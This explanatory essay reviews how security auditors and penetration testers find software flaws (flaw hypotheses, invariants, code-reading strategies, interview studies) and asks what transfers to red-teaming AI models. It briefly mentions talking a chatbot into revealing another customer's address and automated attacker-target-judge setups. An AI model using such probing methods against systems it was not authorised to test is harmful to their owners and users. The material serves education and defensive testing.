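# How expert security auditors and penetration testers find vulnerabilities, and what carries over to testing AI models

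## What auditors and penetration testers do, and how their work is studied

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what the system's rules should forbid. For example, an online shop has a vulnerability if a customer can see someone else's invoice by changing the invoice number in the page's address, even if nothing crashes and the program does exactly what its author wrote. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities in its security glossary, but research on expert skill deals mostly with software.

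People look for such flaws in programs they did not write in a few ways. In a code audit, a person looks for vulnerabilities by reading the source code, the text that programmers write. The shop's auditor would read the function that fetches invoices and notice that it never checks who is requesting them. In a penetration test, a person attacks the running system with its owner's permission, to find vulnerabilities before a hostile attacker does. The shop might hire a tester for a week and give her an ordinary customer account, and she might find the same flaw by typing in a different number. A bug bounty is a company's standing offer of money, a gift or public credit to anyone who finds a vulnerability and reports it. A student who noticed the invoice problem while buying shoes could claim one.

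Companies often have software reviewed in several rounds. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, Votipka (2020) describes review by the developers, then by the company's own security staff, then sometimes by outsiders. Votipka notes that developers know their own component deeply but may not know what an attack looks like, while security specialists know attacks but have to cover the whole codebase and cannot learn every part of it well. Much of the specialists' work therefore goes into making up for not having been there when the software was built.

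### Tools, access and the attack surface

Some of that effort is reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code or documentation. If the shop also has a phone app, a tester can study the installed app's machine instructions to learn what it sends to the shop's server.

Static analysis examines code without running it. A static tool might flag every place in the shop's code where text from a web form goes straight into a database command, and a person must then decide which warnings matter. In a study that Votipka reviews, Thomas and colleagues interviewed 32 members of companies' internal security teams, who named false alarms among their biggest problems with their tools.

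Fuzzing instead runs the program on very many generated inputs and watches for failures. The shop's owner could feed thousands of malformed files to the function that imports supplier catalogues and see which of them crash it. The *Fuzzing* entry in the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary explains that this takes little effort because nobody has to determine the correct output beforehand, as they would for an ordinary software test. The fuzzer looks only for crashes, memory leaks and failures of checks that the programmers built in. Plain fuzzing would therefore miss the invoice flaw, because the page loads without error for the wrong person, and recognising that as a flaw requires knowing how the shop is meant to work.

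A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can influence it. NIST's *attack surface* entry also includes the points where an attacker could extract data. The shop's attack surface includes the login form, the invoice page, and less obvious entry points such as the messages that a payment company's computers send to the shop's server.

Testers also differ in how much they can see. A tester with black-box access, like the hired tester with the customer account, sees only inputs and outputs. A tester with white-box access, like the auditor, also sees the code or the design documents. The term "penetration test" can refer to either. NIST's *penetration testing* entry collects several definitions from different government documents. In one, assessors use all available documentation, including source code, and in another, they mimic real attackers and use real attackers' tools.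 A result from one kind of test is weak evidence of how the same people would have done in the other, and this problem recurs in later comparisons between security work and the testing of AI models.

### Three claims about experts

Descriptions of expert security work tend to repeat three ideas about what the skill consists of. These ideas are easiest to see in the invoice flaw.

One claim is that experts reconstruct what the developers assumed to be true and did not check. The shop's programmer presumably assumed that customers reach invoices by clicking the links on their own account page. On this view, an expert asks what the programmer assumed and then does something the programmer did not expect.

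According to another claim, experts look for broken invariants. An invariant is a statement that must hold in every state of the system, such as "refunds never exceed payments" or "a customer sees only her own invoices". An expert who works this way first decides what must always be true, then looks for a sequence of steps that makes it false.

The remaining claim is that experts draw on their knowledge of past bugs. Web applications have leaked data through guessable record numbers for many years, and someone who has seen this elsewhere will try changing the number almost by reflex, without any theory about the programmer or the shop's rules.

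All three explanations fit the same discovery, which makes the claims hard to test. A tester who found a flaw by habit may later explain it as a matter of assumptions, because that explanation is more interesting and is also true of the flaw. To tell the claims apart, a researcher needs to know what the tester was thinking before finding the flaw. Failing that, the researcher needs a comparison that varies one factor, such as the number of past bugs a person has seen, and holds the rest fixed. Few studies aimed at this, and most had a practical purpose, so their evidence bears on the claims somewhat indirectly. In *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed security professionals to show makers of automated tools what the work involves, and Votipka wanted better tools and training.

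### How researchers study the work

Most of this research starts with interviews, the easiest way to reach people who are scarce and busy. Happe and Cito spoke to twelve professionals. Votipka interviewed 25 people in 2017, ten software testers and fifteen "white-hat" hackers, who attack systems in order to report the flaws. Those interviews lasted 40 to 75 minutes and used hierarchical task analysis, in which the interviewer breaks a job into goals and sub-goals and asks what triggers each one, what the person does, and how they know it is finished. The technique exists because experts do parts of their work automatically and leave those steps out when simply asked how they find bugs.

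Researchers analyze interviews by labeling passages with codes, such as "reads old bug reports", and checking whether two people who label independently agree. Votipka's two coders first reached 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement while allowing for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. That was too low for firm conclusions, so they sharpened the definitions of the 16 weakest of their 85 codes, recoded all the interviews and reached 0.85. This process guards against one researcher's idiosyncratic interpretation but doesn't check whether the interviewees described their work correctly.

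People interviewed about their work forget things, and they may overstate or understate their skill. The sample consists of volunteers, who are likely to care about security if the study is advertised as being about it, and the most secretive hackers never reply. Researchers usually stop recruiting when new interviews bring up no new themes, commonly after twelve to twenty people. This works for finding the range of things experts mention, but it gives poor estimates of how common each one is. Votipka reports how many people mentioned each idea but declines to run statistical tests on the counts, because a person who did not mention something may simply not have thought of it. So if fourteen of fifteen hackers describe a habit, it is probably widespread, but if only four do, it is unclear whether the other eleven share it. Interviews also cannot show that a habit works. An expert may sincerely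 report thinking about developers' assumptions but succeed for another reason.

For a second study, Votipka watched 16 reverse engineers recreate a recent job while sharing their screens over a video call. They opened the tools they had used and repeated their steps, including the dead ends. The sessions averaged 70 minutes. The interviewer, who had six years of professional experience in the field, asked questions when the participant chose between two courses of action, formed a guess about the program, ran or read code to test the guess, or recognised a beacon, which is a familiar pattern in code that suggests what the code does. This method, the Critical Decision Method, comes from research on how professionals such as firefighters make decisions under real conditions. Unlike a plain interview, it lets the researcher see and ask about actions that the participant would not have thought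 worth mentioning.

Votipka watched participants repeat work they had already finished, though, and a step that was a lucky guess the first time can look like a deduction when repeated. Votipka considered giving people an unfamiliar program instead but judged it impractical, since the jobs that participants showed had originally taken them anywhere from several hours to weeks. Because of secrecy, three of the 16 could not show any of their normal work and demonstrated on a practice program, and several others held back details such as the list of keywords they search for. Votipka thinks this did little harm, because they still described their general procedure. That seems fair for the model of the procedure, but less so for the claim about past bugs, since an expert's knowledge of those bugs may be kept in exactly such a list.

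In a think-aloud study, the participant says what she is thinking as she works on a problem that is new to her, which removes hindsight from her account. But talking takes attention and may change how she works, and her automatic steps still go unreported because she never thinks of them in words. The task also has to fit into an hour or two.

Experiments that give everyone the same task have a known answer, which the designs above lack. In an experiment that Votipka summarises, Edmundson and colleagues asked people to review code containing three confirmed vulnerabilities. They could therefore compare people with more and less experience on equal terms and count what each person missed, which interviews can't reveal because experts can't report bugs they didn't notice. Such experiments are less realistic than audits, however. A program small enough for an experiment spares participants the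 hardest part of a real audit, which is deciding where in a huge codebase to look, and participants usually have good reason to suspect that there is something to find. The choice of bugs can also skew the results, because textbook flaws reward people who remember textbook flaws and so bias the test towards the claim about past bugs. Samples are small when the participants are specialists. Becker and colleagues had eight participants in a study of how engineers reverse-engineer computer chips, and Bryant observed four people on a prepared reverse-engineering task.

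A contest can reduce the trade-off. In the *Build It, Break It, Fix It* competitions, teams had just under two weeks to write a program to a common specification, and then attacked each other's programs. Votipka and colleagues spent six months examining 94 of the entries and the 182 distinct vulnerabilities in them. Entries written to the same specification can be compared more fairly than unrelated real projects, and two weeks is far longer than a laboratory session. But the contestants, many of whom were enrolled in online security courses, knew that rivals would attack their work, and few commercial programmers write with that in mind.

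The last kind of evidence is the record of bugs already found, kept in public vulnerability databases, the histories of open-source projects and the payment records of bug bounties. These records cover real software, don't rely on people's memories or on observing them at work, and can be large. Studies have covered years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, and Maillart and colleagues examined 35 public bounty programmes. However, the records leave out failed searches and bugs that nobody has found or reported, and they usually don't show how the finder thought. They also depend on where people choose to look. Maillart and colleagues saw bounty hunters move to newly opened programmes, so a cluster of reports may mean that the software is weak or only that its bounty programme is new.

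### Why people ask about AI models

Model red-teaming means trying to make an AI model, or a product built on one, behave in ways its makers do not want. A red-teamer might try to talk a customer-service chatbot into revealing another customer's address. Some of this work is automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes set-ups in which one model produces the attacks, a second is the target, and a third judges the target's responses.

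AI red teaming takes its name from security, where a red team plays the attacker, so it is natural to ask whether the skills carry over too. Black-box and white-box access also have counterparts in AI testing. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access to a model as sending it queries and reading the outputs, and white-box access as extending to its training data and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). According to the glossary, most outside evaluators get only black-box access.

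Researchers disagree about how much of security testing carries over to AI. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming is a branch of security red-teaming, because a deployed AI system is mostly ordinary software around a model and an attacker takes the easiest way in. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. In those papers, no security team reported attacking an AI component, and no AI team reported scanning the system or analysing it for vulnerabilities beforehand. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also urges AI testers to adopt what security testers have learned from decades of testing and reporting. Others hold that AI is fundamentally different from software and that the structure of security testing would get in the way while the field is changing so fast. Some of them want separate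 bounties and reporting centres for AI flaws.

Sinha and colleagues accept much of the premise. They note that programmers write source code for people to read and that its common vulnerabilities come from specific mistakes, whereas models fail in ways that their makers do not foresee and often cannot explain afterwards. This bears directly on the three claims. An auditor who wonders what the shop's programmer took for granted can think about that programmer and examine the line of code where the assumption shows. Nobody wrote, line by line, how a language model should answer, so a tester who wants to reason the same way has to find something in the model, or in the software around it, to reason about.

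## How practitioners describe their own method

Security testers have written down how they work since the 1970s, mostly to train other testers. The System Development Corporation, which tested its clients' operating systems for weaknesses, developed an approach called the flaw hypothesis methodology, and UC Davis (2025) still teaches it to computer security students. A flaw hypothesis is a guess that a specific weakness exists, worded so that a check can confirm or refute it. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, gave the US Navy a full account of the method after about twenty years of using it. Code auditors have their own manuals, which differ from Weissman's on where to look but follow a similar cycle of guessing and checking.

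### Guessing at flaws and checking the guesses

The testers start by studying the system. Weissman defines a flaw as an undocumented capability that someone could use to break the security policy, so testers have to know what the system is supposed to do before they can recognise a flaw. He wants some of the team to know the target already and the vendor's staff to brief the rest. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues describe how a graduate class with no training in penetration testing applied the method to the University of Michigan's main computer system. The class spent its first few weeks attending lectures by the staff who ran the system and studying the system's internal documentation.

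Then the team holds a brainstorming session. Members go through the design piece by piece and write down ways it might fail, each on its own sheet. Weissman lists the ten sources of suggestions he considers most productive, beginning with known flaws in similar systems. The list also includes unclear designs, departures from the security policy, odd system behaviour, careless operating habits, and assumptions about the conditions in which the system starts. Weissman remarks that designers make many assumptions and document them badly, and that an attack will succeed wherever the real starting conditions differ from those the designers assumed. He also sends testers to the interfaces between parts of a system, because managers seldom make anyone responsible for designing them. Coding errors come last, since many are just typing mistakes and Weissman saw no logic in them that a tester could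 follow.

Because a team can't check every flaw it suspects, the testers rank the sheets by how likely the flaw is, how much damage it would do and how much work the check would take, and they usually drop the lowest-ranked ones. They check most of the others by reading code and documents, and run a live test mainly when a flaw is complicated or depends on timing. Weissman writes that for an operating system with weak security, four people working for six months typically write about 1,000 sheets, check about 400 of them and confirm 50 to 100 flaws. So even after dropping its least promising guesses, the team fails to confirm between three-quarters and seven-eighths of those it checks.

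Weissman also wants testers to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists. He argues that giving them a target file makes them spend time building and debugging a break-in when they could be looking for more flaws. In the early 1980s, an agency challenged a test team to read a dummy file on a system it thought was well protected. The team found the flaws it expected within the first hour and planted code to get around the access controls, but a small error in the code made a terminal print endlessly in front of the agency's observer. The agency called off the exercise, convinced that it needed a proper assessment.

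After confirming a flaw, the testers ask why it is there. Weissman cites a 1975 test of an IBM operating system by his colleague Linde, in which the testers traced a simple coding error to a macro, a piece of code that programmers reuse by name. The error therefore appeared in many of the places where programmers had used the macro. The Michigan students found a routine that checked a list of memory addresses from a user's program and then relied on the list, although the user could arrange for it to change in between. Several other routines had the same weakness, which the students generalized as checking something at one moment and using it at another. Testers use general statements like this to make new guesses, then repeat the process. At the end, they recommend repairs, or extra protection around flaws that are impractical to repair.

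The students didn't see how serious this flaw was until they worked out that anyone who could alter one protected area of memory could take control of the whole system. They then stopped studying attacks that required such control to begin with, including attacks on the input and output code, which had been a favourite target in other systems. Their knowledge of this system's structure saved them the hours they would have spent on that code if they had worked from a list of common flaws.

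### Ways of reading code

Weissman's method covers the whole system, including whether an operator can trust the tape he loads. Code auditors have a narrower job. Their best-known manual is *The Art of Software Security Assessment* (2006), by Mark Dowd, John McDonald and Justin Schuh. In the preface, they complain that books on secure programming taught people to avoid flaws and books on penetration testing taught people to exploit them, but hardly anyone explained how to find them. They group auditing strategies into code comprehension, candidate points and design generalisation.

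Code comprehension means reading code to understand how it works. In an online shop, an auditor might follow what a customer types from the web form through every function that handles it. This is slow, so it suits a small or critical piece of code, or the early days of an audit, when the auditor doesn't yet know how the parts fit together. It can turn up flaws of any kind, including kinds the auditor has never seen.

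An auditor who works from candidate points begins with a list of suspicious places, which may come from a static analysis tool or a search for functions that programmers often misuse. The auditor then checks whether an outsider can reach each place with harmful data. Auditors use this method when the codebase is large and time is short. It depends heavily on knowledge of past bugs, because it misses any kind of flaw that nobody thought to put on the list.

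In design generalisation, the auditor reads the code and reconstructs the design behind it, asking what rule a module enforces and what it relies on other modules to have done already. The auditor then looks for places where that design is unsound or where the code departs from it. This works best once the auditor has read a fair amount of the code, and is particularly useful when the design documents are missing or out of date. Auditors tend to find logic flaws this way, such as a page that shows an invoice to the wrong customer. Of the three strategies, this one best matches the claim that experts reconstruct developers' assumptions.

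Auditors are supposed to move between the strategies. The manual describes a review as a repeated cycle of planning, working and reflecting, so an auditor who gets lost while trying to understand the code can switch to checking a list of suspicious points for a while.

Dowd also described the work in a set of conference slides, *The Science of Code Auditing* (Dowd, Mehta and Wheeler, 2006), which divides it into hunting and verifying. The auditor hunts by marking every place where outside data enters and every routine that allocates or copies memory, then following the references between them and taking notes. The auditor verifies a possible bug by tracing backwards from it to see whether it is real, and runs the program only if reading the code can't settle the question. Many of the examples in the slides are small coding errors, such as a loop with the wrong limit or a number that unexpectedly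 turns negative. Weissman had thought such errors unpromising. He had also noted that early pattern-matching tools failed partly because there were so many languages and machines, and that they might do better once the industry settled on a few. That may explain some of the difference between his view and the slides, since by 2006 auditors had seen the same mistakes in C many times.

Dowd and colleagues also warn that an auditor who guesses how a function behaves will either overlook a bug or report one that doesn't exist. The developers' comments can mislead too, since they record what the developers believed. So the auditor has to learn what the developers assumed without coming to share those assumptions, which is hard after several days of reading their code.

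*In code we trust*, by Wei of the security company Sophos, suggests looking for exceptions as an easier way to work out a system's rules. If most of a program's administrative functions make a certain permission check and one doesn't, the majority show what the developers intended and the odd one out is worth reading closely. The auditor needs no design document, but the method only helps where the developers got the rule right most of the time. A mistake they repeated everywhere would look like the rule. Wei also treats every published security fix as a lead to similar flaws nearby.

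How far an auditor should follow any one lead depends on what the client wants. The essay *Code auditing is not the same as vulnerability research* (pacibsp, 2024) draws a distinction that pacibsp, who has worked on a large company's security team, has often seen companies miss. A code audit should improve the code as much as possible in a fixed time, so the auditor quickly decides which parts matter and finds as many bugs as possible. Vulnerability research should show the company which weaknesses a real attacker could use and what would get in the attacker's way, so the researcher finds fewer bugs and spends far longer on each.

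The essay recommends an audit for new code that ships in eight weeks and that no one has reviewed. Its example of when to choose research instead is a company that finds hundreds of shallow bugs in a library by fuzzing and considers replacing the library at great expense. If the program only uses the library on files the company supplies, outsiders can't reach those bugs, and replacing the library would add almost no security. Companies tend to choose audits even when they need research, because they can count bugs, while a researcher who reports that the code is solid may have done excellent work or none. The same distinction also limits Weissman's complaint about the dummy file. His approach suits an owner who wants as many flaws repaired as possible, but an owner who wants to know how far a real intruder would get might reasonably ask for the break-in.

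### Invariants as a working tool

An invariant, a statement that must always hold, gives the auditor something definite to check. Weissman sets out the reasoning, which is mathematical induction. If a system starts in a secure state and can change only through a fixed set of operations, each of which keeps a secure state secure, then every state it can reach is secure. The auditor therefore needs to show that the invariant is true at the start and that every operation preserves it.

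A tester attacks the premises. Someone may have created an account with more permissions than it should have, so the system didn't start in a secure state. An intruder may have added code that gives the system an operation outside the fixed set. Or an operation in the set may turn a secure state into an insecure one. The argument helps a tester by dividing a vague worry about the whole system into questions about one operation at a time. The conclusion covers only the property *I* defines, so a proof that only authorised people can read a file doesn't establish whether an intruder can delete it.

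Weissman was concerned with military computers and who could read which secrets. Auditors of smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, now use invariants as an everyday tool. Trail of Bits' *Inside EthCC[8]* summarises a July 2025 talk by Nicolas Donboly, an engineer at that security firm, on how to become an auditor. Donboly advises auditors to read the code and its business rules until they have a mental model of how it works, then take an attacker's view and look for edge cases and interactions that the developers didn't foresee. They should also write down invariants, the properties that must always be true, and use a fuzzing tool to test them over millions of possible states. Trail of Bits claims that this often uncovers serious problems that manual review might miss, but gives no counts. Donboly also tells beginners to study past audit reports, so his advice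 covers all three common claims about experts.

### A refund flaw from start to finish

Suppose an online shop sells an item at 20 and takes 10 off any order of three. A customer buys three and pays 50. The shop's refund function pays back the list price of each returned item, so she receives 60 when she returns all three.

A tester begins by learning how the shop's orders work. She notices that the checkout takes the discount off the whole order, while the refund function handles one item at a time. Two programmers may well have written these functions in different months. She asks what the programmer who wrote the refund function must have believed, which is probably that customers paid the list price for every item. That is true of every order without a discount, so the programmer's ordinary tests would have passed.

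She also writes down the invariant that, for any order, the total refunded, *R*, never exceeds the total paid, *P*. When the customer has just paid, *R* is 0 and *P* is 50, so the invariant holds. Each return adds 20 to *R*, so *R* is 40 after two returns and 60 after three, which is more than 50. The return operation therefore doesn't preserve the invariant.

A tester who returned only one or two items would have seen nothing wrong by this measure. A stricter invariant would be that the refund for an item never exceeds what the customer paid for it. If the shop spreads the discount evenly, each item cost her 16.67, and the first refund of 20 breaks the rule. But the shop may never have decided how to spread a discount, and the tester can't write the stricter invariant until it does.

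She hypothesizes that returning every item in a discounted order refunds more than the customer paid. If she has the source code, she can read the refund function to see whether it uses the payment record, then look for a later step that might cap the total. Without the code, she buys three items with the discount in a test copy of the shop, returns them all and checks the refund. A refund of 60 confirms the hypothesis, and 50 refutes it. She should also repeat the test without the discount. If she pays 60 and gets back 60, the extra 10 in the first test came from the discount and not from another fault in the refund code.

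To generalise, the tester looks for the flaw behind the particular numbers. The refund function uses the current list price as a stand-in for the amount paid, so anything that makes the two differ should produce a wrong refund. For example, if a customer buys three items at the full price of 20 each and the shop then raises the price to 25, the customer can return them and receive 75 after paying 60, with no discount involved. The tester would then check orders paid for partly with loyalty points, and any other function that looks up a price again after the sale, such as one for exchanges or store credit.

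This step also affects the repair. The quickest fix is to refuse any refund that would take the total above 50. That restores the invariant, but a customer could still return two items for 40 and keep the third for a net price of 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the shop intended by the offer. Calculating refunds from the payment record is a better repair because it handles both discounts and price rises, although the shop still has to decide what happens to a three-item discount when the customer keeps only one item.

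A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss this flaw however long it ran, just as it would miss the invoice flaw, because the program pays out the 60 without an error. The same fuzzer could find the flaw if the tester gave it the invariant. After every operation, it would compare *R* with *P* for each order and stop when *R* was larger. It would need to generate a discounted order followed by three returns, which is not rare if it creates orders and returns at random. The tester has to state the rule, but doesn't have to guess what the programmer believed or even think about discounts. Stating the rule takes some knowledge of the business, though. A shop that sometimes refunds an order in full and adds 5 as an apology for late delivery would legitimately break this invariant, and the tester would have to rewrite it.

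### How far to trust the accounts

Practitioners write these accounts to teach how experts should work, and they didn't measure whether experts do work that way. Austin (2007) doubted it. In a review of the auditing manual, he welcomed its chapters on planning because he thought too many people start reading code without a plan.

Weissman's figures come closest to a measurement, but they count what teams produced, with no comparison to teams that worked differently. The targets were also weak. He quotes another group that used the method on an IBM operating system, found more than twenty weaknesses in under ten working hours, and kept finding them at about one per person per hour. Testers with almost any sensible approach might have done well against such a system. Weissman ranks past flaws among the best starting points and may be right, but he doesn't publish how many flaws each of his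 ten sources produced, so his figures don't show whether past bugs or hidden assumptions lead to more discoveries.

The Michigan project is better evidence that people can learn the method. In one term, twelve students without training in penetration testing found several ways to take complete control of a system that their university relied on. But they had used the system for years, and they had its full documentation and help from the people who ran it. No comparison class worked without the method, so there is no way to tell how much of the students' success came from the method rather than from their access and familiarity.

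Worked examples have a different weakness. The writer already knows the flaw, so the tester in the example guesses right the first time. Weissman's tally of hundreds of dead ends is probably more realistic, but manuals seldom include dead ends. If experts choose their guesses better than beginners do, their skill lies largely in deciding what not to check, and the manuals offer little help with that beyond advice to rank the sheets and trust experience. Researchers who wanted to know how experts make those choices, and whether they really think about developers' assumptions, had to ask them or watch them work.

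## Interviews with hackers, testers and penetration testers

In April and May 2017, Votipka interviewed ten testers, who check software for their employers before release, and fifteen white-hat hackers, who look for the same flaws but mostly after release, often for a bounty. Votipka and colleagues published the results in 2018 as *Hackers vs. Testers*. The comparison matters financially to companies because, as *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) points out, a bounty programme adds little security if outside hunters work like a company's own security team and find similar flaws. In that case, the company might do better to spend the money on its own staff.

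### Six phases and a loop

Both groups described much the same process, which Votipka divides into six phases. Suppose a hacker is examining the online shop. Before she uses the site or reads any code, she gathers information, such as which bugs people have already reported and which ready-made components the shop uses. Then she tries to understand the program by opening an account, buying and returning something, and reading whatever code the shop sends to her browser. Next she identifies the attack surface, the points where she can send her own input to the shop's server. In the exploration phase, she sends unusual input to those points and watches the responses. In the recognition phase, she realises that one of the responses reveals a vulnerability. Finally, she reports it in enough detail for the shop's developers to understand and fix it. A tester inside the company goes through the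 same phases but can start from the specification and ask the programmers questions.

People usually repeat these phases, looping between understanding the program, mapping the attack surface and exploring it until they recognise something. If the hacker returns one item from a discounted order and gets back more than she expected, she has learned something about how the shop calculates refunds. She goes back to understanding the program and may notice that exchanges use the same calculation, which gives her another place to explore. The loop resembles Weissman's cycle of guessing and checking, although Weissman's teams wrote their guesses down together and ranked them before checking any. Votipka later watched reverse engineers work and needed only three phases to describe what they did.

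Four of the hackers described going in the opposite direction, starting from code that looks insecure and working backwards to find out whether an outsider can reach it. Dowd and colleagues recommend this method in their auditing manual, where they call it candidate points, so at least some hackers use a method found in the manuals.

### Past bugs and developers' assumptions

Because the process was so similar, Votipka attributes the groups' different results mainly to what people bring to it: experience of finding vulnerabilities, knowledge of the underlying systems, access to the development process, and motivation. Experience bears most directly on the claim about past bugs. Fourteen of the fifteen hackers and six of the ten testers said that experience had taught them to recognise patterns that tend to indicate problems. Eleven hackers and nine testers keep a list of past bugs, on paper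 or in their heads.

Nearly all the testers keep a list, so having one doesn't set the hackers apart, but its contents might. In the dissertation, Votipka concludes that experts and non-experts use the same process and differ in the variety of security experience that informs their searches. A tester who has spent ten years on the shop's software may know dozens of checkout bugs and nothing about flaws in banking apps. A hacker who has moved between companies has probably seen fewer checkout bugs but more kinds of mistake.

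One hacker's story supports this more directly than the counts do. The hacker spent a summer looking for vulnerabilities without success, then read bug reports for similar programs and succeeded in about a month. The other interviews don't show someone's results improving soon after they learned something new. But after a summer of practice, the hacker might have succeeded that month anyway. Someone who read bug reports and still found nothing would also have had less reason to mention it.

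Fewer people (two testers and six hackers) talked about spotting a gap between what the developers assumed and what the program does. All fifteen hackers said that they infer the developer's intent from the code. This is a step towards finding such a gap, but it doesn't show that they all reconstruct the developer's assumptions. A hacker who reads the shop's refund function can see that the developer meant to give customers their money back, but may not notice that the developer assumed every customer had paid the list price.

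Hackers also have to infer what the code is meant to do before they can say it is wrong, because nobody gives them the specification. This habit may therefore come more from working outside the company than from skill.

Interviewees may not mention all their habits, so a low count such as six of fifteen is less reliable than a high one such as fourteen. The interviews are therefore good evidence that hackers use patterns from past bugs, but weak evidence about how many look for mistaken assumptions.

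Researchers can make such counts more reliable. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) describes a survey in which bounty hunters were asked to list every factor they consider when choosing a programme, and to keep trying to recall more, including factors they don't think about every time. A factor that few people list after such prompting is probably uncommon. The questions covered why hunters join and leave programmes, but researchers could use the same technique to ask how they find bugs.

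Votipka also didn't measure success. Participants rated their own skill, and no one compared how much they found in the same program, so the data can't show whether hackers who keep a list do better than those who don't. Comparisons between hackers and testers are also unreliable because the hackers available for an interview in 2017 had already been selected for finding vulnerabilities. A hacker who never finds one earns no bounties and will probably give up, whereas a tester who never finds one may still be good at the rest of the job and keep it.

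### Penetration testers and the clock

Happe and Cito interviewed twelve penetration testers, who work to a much tighter schedule. The testers worked directly for clients, mostly on web applications and company networks. Happe and Cito believed theirs was the first study of how hackers work, and they don't discuss Votipka's interviews in their review of earlier research, so they presumably arrived at their themes independently. They found participants through security companies, contests, conferences and introductions from earlier interviewees. The study covered roughly Central Europe. All twelve participants were men, and they had worked for nine years on average.

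According to these testers, a vulnerability assessment, a broad sweep for known problems, takes one person two to four days. A penetration test takes one or two people five to ten days. Only red-teaming, in which a team of three or four secretly tries to reach a target inside a company, lasts a month or more. These time limits rule out some methods. Only one participant mentioned using fuzzing to find vulnerabilities, and that person was moving to other work because fuzzing took so much time and so many resources.

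Happe and Cito asked how testers decide where to look. Many first said they went by intuition, so the interviewers asked follow-up questions about what that intuition was based on. They counted how many of the twelve testers mentioned each theme.

| What leads a tester to a particular spot | Interviewees who mentioned it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Experience, including vulnerabilities seen before | 12 |
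| The technology, such as a programming language with a bad reputation | 11 |
| A feature that is hard to build securely, such as file uploads | 10 |
| A model of how the program ought to behave | 9 |
| Intuition | 8 |
| Which attack would be cheapest or most effective | 7 |
| Knowing the client from earlier jobs | 4 |

The three most common answers all depend on past bugs. A tester pays attention to a file upload because earlier uploads had vulnerabilities. Even intuition, which one interviewee compared to an organ that "tingles if an operation looks fishy", came largely from earlier tests, hacking contests and jobs with similar clients. Testers also said that if they had recently read about a vulnerability, they would research it when they saw something like it at work. One keeps a map of topics from everyday reading and consults it during jobs.

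Some of this experience came from writing software. One interviewee, who used to program in C and C++, looks for the errors "that I made back then". For someone like him, who was once the developer, drawing on past bugs and reconstructing a developer's assumptions may be the same skill, and an interview can't separate the two.

The testers also rely on checklists and colleagues to remember past bugs. All the web testers combined free exploration with checklists, often based on standards from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on web security. Companies extend these lists from their own experience and seldom publish the extended versions. Happe and Cito call colleagues a "human checklist" because testers can ask them to share their experience. One reason for the lists is that people get tired. At least one tester said that web tests become monotonous and that motivation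 drops after three or four days.

Past bugs are prominent partly because of the work these testers do. Happe and Cito distinguish security practitioners, who test for clients, from security researchers, who may spend years on one kind of attack. Practitioners spend most of their time on known vulnerabilities and careless configuration. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) adds that they depend on large online collections of known weaknesses, such as HackTricks. Someone with a week to test a company's network would do better to check for servers missing last year's updates than to look for a new flaw in Windows. A study of researchers might well have found past bugs less important and an understanding of the particular program more important.

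Happe and Cito add that their interviewees may be subject to survivorship bias. Testers look where they have found vulnerabilities before, find more there, and conclude that their instincts are good. They would never learn about flaws in the places they skip. Finding one vulnerability also draws other people's attention to the same area, so more turn up there, making it look even weaker. Testers could therefore trust their experience equally whether it led them to the weakest parts of a system or just the most familiar ones.

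### Guessing the rules

Nine of the twelve said that they build a model of how the program should behave and then look for behaviour that doesn't fit. The clearest example is checking who may see what, which takes most of a web tester's time. This kind of check would catch the shop's invoice flaw. The tester asks the client for an account in each group of users, such as customers, warehouse staff and managers, then logs in as one user and tries to open data that belongs to another.

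To judge the results, she needs to know what each group is allowed to do. If the client hasn't documented the rules, she works them out approximately by trying things and drawing on experience. Sometimes this isn't enough. She may expect the system to refuse her request and instead receive data that she can't clearly assign to the current user or to anyone else. In the shop, that might be an invoice with a number and an amount but no name. She can ask the client, but the interviewees considered this slow and tried to avoid it.

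Neither Votipka nor Happe and Cito report interviewees talking about invariants. Still, the access rules that these testers reconstruct are effectively invariants, since "a customer sees only her own invoices" has to hold whatever the customer does. The testers' other models are less exact. When a tester types a stray quotation mark into a form and the database returns an error, she has noticed something odd about a single response. Smart contract auditors, by contrast, write down a rule and look for a sequence of steps that breaks it. These interviews suggest that testers look for broken expectations and state an exact rule mainly when the subject requires one. Vocabulary could explain part of the difference, since people who learn from contests and online write-ups may never come across the word "invariant".

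Checking the rules may matter more now than it did earlier in these testers' careers. Five interviewees talked about web frameworks, the ready-made foundations on which programmers build websites. Frameworks block many common attacks by default, and several web testers complained that attacks that were common ten years earlier now seldom work and mostly serve as teaching examples. One said that frameworks have led testers to look more for flaws in "business logic", meaning what the program is supposed to do for the business. The refund flaw is an example. A list of past bugs helps a tester less when the framework already prevents most of them, because the remaining flaws depend on what the particular shop sells and promises. Several interviewees were considering a different specialism.

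### Inside access

Unlike outside hackers, Votipka's testers have contact with the people who build the software. Votipka found that this both helps and hinders them. Testers can notice some of the developers' mistaken assumptions, but they can also adopt others. Suppose a tester at the shop sits in on the meeting where the programmers plan the refund function. One of them mentions that it will look up the price in the catalogue, and the tester asks what happens when the customer had a discount. An outsider would need many test purchases to learn that refunds use the catalogue price. But in the same meeting the tester may hear that only warehouse staff can mark a parcel as returned. Everybody in the room believes it, so she believes it too and never tries to mark one from a customer's account.

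An outsider doesn't know what everyone at the company believes, so she may try something that insiders consider impossible. Dowd and colleagues warn that auditors can start to share the developers' view after several days in their code, and a tester who has worked beside the developers for years has had much longer to absorb it. Companies therefore have a reason to use both in-house testers and outsiders, even if both follow the same process. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* cites theoretical work by Brady and colleagues, who argue that having different teams test a product in parallel is efficient because they probably try different things and draw on different expertise.

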